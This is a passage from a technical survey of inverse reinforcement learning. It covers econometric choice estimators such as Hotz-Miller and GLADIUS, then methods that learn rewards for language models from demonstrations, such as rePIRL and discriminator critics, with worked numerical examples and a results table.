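Economists developed methods for much the same model, as Rawat and Rust explain in their survey. Economists assume that a person always chooses the best option but also responds to factors the researcher cannot see. If these factors follow a Gumbel distribution, a standard assumption in economics, the choice probabilities are the same as in the maximum causal entropy model.

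Rust's *nested fixed point* algorithm from the 1980s searches over θ and solves the softened recursion for every trial value. Like the exact maximum entropy method, it is slow with many states. In 1993, Hotz and Miller avoided the repeated solutions by using the observed choices to estimate what the future is worth. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, their *two-step estimator* works as follows.

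1. Estimate the probability π̂(a | s) of each action in each state from the data, for instance by counting, and estimate the transition probabilities in the same way.
2. For each state and action, compute R(s, a), the expected total of each feature if the person takes that action and then follows π̂. Also compute e(s, a), the expected total of −log π̂ over the later choices.
3. Fit θ in π_θ(a | s) ∝ exp(θ·R(s, a) + e(s, a)). This is a logistic regression, because R and e stay fixed.

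The correction e accounts for the value of having options. In the earlier example of three equally good routes, two share their first stretch of road. R is the same for both initial turns. Drivers who take the shared stretch later split evenly between its two routes, so e is −log ½, or 0.69, for the turn onto that stretch and 0 for the other turn. The turn onto the shared stretch therefore has probability exp(0.69)/(exp(0.69) + 1), or two thirds, which gives each route one third, as in the trajectory model.

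The most demanding calculations happen once, before the search for θ, but errors in the first step carry over to θ. An action with a true probability of 1% has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 observations. Its estimated probability is then zero, and the logarithm of zero is negative infinity. *Nested pseudo-likelihood*, by Aguirregabiria and Mira, reduces the problem by computing new action probabilities from the fitted θ and repeating the procedure. If the procedure converges, it gives the same estimate as the full maximum-likelihood search, usually with much less computation.

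More recent versions don't need the transition probabilities. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025) estimate R and e from recorded transitions by *temporal-difference learning*, which adjusts the prediction for one state to agree with the observed reward or feature plus the prediction for the next state. They then correct the fit for errors in these estimates. *GLADIUS*, by Kang and colleagues (2025), trains one network for Q and another for the expected value of the next state, and obtains the reward by subtraction. Its proof of global convergence assumes that the networks can represent the true functions.

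GLADIUS also requires a known reward for one action in each state. An option to leave often provides one. In a study of serialised fiction by Lee and colleagues (2026), readers could stop after any episode, and the researchers set the reward for stopping to zero. If the assumed reward is wrong, the model may still fit the observed choices perfectly but predict choices incorrectly under new conditions.

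These estimators suit problems where there are thousands of records of people choosing among a few options and nobody can run experiments. In the peg task, twenty demonstrations are too few to estimate the probability of every combination of seven motor torques, so these estimators would not suit it.

### Rewards for language models

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. The dynamics are known because they only add that token to the text, and the model gives the exact probability of every action. The difficulty is the number of trajectories. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵¹⁸ possible answers of 100 tokens.

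Developers often use people's preferences between pairs of answers as training data. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), these labels are noisy and expensive, and sharing data with annotators can raise privacy problems. Developers can use demonstrations instead, and recent methods for learning from them differ mainly in how they handle the partition function.

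Li and colleagues avoid it by using the link between IQ-Learn and cloning. Developers call cloning *supervised fine-tuning*, and a fine-tuned model's token probabilities already contain a shaped reward. But log π is never positive, so maximising its sum favours short answers. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probability from a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning:

r(s, a) = log π_final(a | s) − log π_halfway(a | s).

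A token whose probability rose from 0.5 to 0.6 in the second half of training gets a reward of 0.18, and one whose probability fell from 0.2 to 0.1 gets −0.69. Reinforcement learning on this reward continues the changes that fine-tuning began.

The tests used four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and 100,000 demonstrations. GPT-4o, as the judge, preferred the new answers to those of the fine-tuned model in 55 to 67% of comparisons on three benchmarks. Without the subtraction, the figure was 40 to 51%. This suggests that the improvement comes from the comparison with the halfway model rather than from the reward that the theory recovers. Under the maximum entropy objective, the best policy for the reward log π_final is the fine-tuned model itself, so optimizing that reward would not improve the model.

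*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the partition function Z by importance sampling, as guided cost learning does. It learns a reward for each token of a solution to a mathematics or coding problem. The demonstrations are four solutions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet to each of 7,000 problems per subject. The model being trained writes four more solutions to each problem, and these get importance weights.

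The method differs from the estimator in two ways. It computes the reward gradient from the average reward per token instead of the total, to make the reward harder to exploit. It also adds the model's own correct solutions to the demonstrations and uses only the incorrect ones as background samples. Wu and colleagues found that this made training much more stable, but it requires knowing the right answers. In their main experiments, they also reward the policy directly for correctness.

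| Method, starting from Qwen3-4B-Base | Mathematics average | Coding average |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30.5% | 34.0% |
| Behavioural cloning | 25.7% | 31.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on correctness alone | 38.4% | 35.5% |
| rePIRL | 41.6% | 39.8% |

Cloning made this model worse, but adding the learned reward to the correctness signal helped. In a separate test, a smaller model trained with only the learned reward gained 13.6 percentage points on one mathematics benchmark.

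The results do not show that the partition function estimate is accurate. By the end of training, the policy's entropy was about 0.11 per token. At that level, 100 extra tokens typically make a solution about 60,000 (e¹¹) times less probable. The importance weight divides by this probability, so it becomes 60,000 times larger unless the solution's total reward is correspondingly lower. With four solutions per problem, one long failed solution could have nearly all the weight. The method may work because its gradient still separates good solutions from bad ones, much as the relative entropy method worked with ten random trajectories.

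Most other methods for language models train a classifier, which has no explicit partition function. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) trains a discriminator on developer-chosen features of each answer and uses the discriminator's log-output as the reward. The developer can then train the model on this reward or generate several answers and keep the one with the highest reward. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), the critic is itself a reasoning model that learns to tell the expert's answers from the policy's.

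A classifier trained to distinguish expert solutions from the policy's can succeed by recognising the expert's writing style. To counter this, *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* labels the policy's solutions by whether their final answers match the expert's, and adds expert solutions with deliberately inserted errors as negatives, so that both classes contain both styles. These labels can be wrong because a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

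Language models can also write the reward function. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) use one to propose reward functions as code and improve them by evolutionary search against expert trajectories. They report accurate rewards for simulated robots, grid worlds and Android phone tasks. An engineer can read and test such code, which is an advantage over a neural network when the reward has to work in new conditions.

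### Where sampled estimates are still useful

Sampled trajectories remain common, but importance weights are now less common. ML-IRL and PIRO compare demonstrations with fresh runs from the current policy and rely on that policy being close to optimal for the current reward. He and colleagues do the same in the payment system, where a simulator based on the company's risk controls predicts whether each payment would succeed. Unweighted samples make sense when runs are easy to collect, because discarded runs are then easy to replace. Importance weights are worth using when runs are hard to collect and short enough for the weights to stay reasonably even.

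Some problems require Z even if fitting a single reward does not. Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, train an agent to reach many goals and then ask which goal a single demonstration was aiming for. By Bayes' rule, the probability of goal g after seeing trajectory τ is

p(g | τ) ∝ p(g) · exp(r_g(τ)) / Z_g.

Each goal has its own Z, which is larger for goals that are easy to reach. Suppose two goals are equally likely beforehand, and a demonstration earns a reward of 2.0 under the easy one, where log Z is 1.8, and 1.5 under the hard one, where log Z is 0.2. Ignoring Z would favour the easy goal. Including Z makes the hard goal three times as likely as the easy one, because a run aimed at another goal would seldom earn 1.5 under the hard goal. Wantlin and colleagues prove that an earlier method without this correction can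 misidentify what the demonstrator was doing.

When an agent chooses its own goals during practice, it knows which goal led to each trajectory. A network can then learn to predict the goal from the trajectory, which approximates p(g | τ) directly, without estimating the partition function Z for each goal. This works because the set of possible rewards is simple, with one reward for each goal state. The approach would not suit a task such as pouring, where how the robot moves matters as much as where it ends up, unless the state also recorded the relevant parts of the motion.
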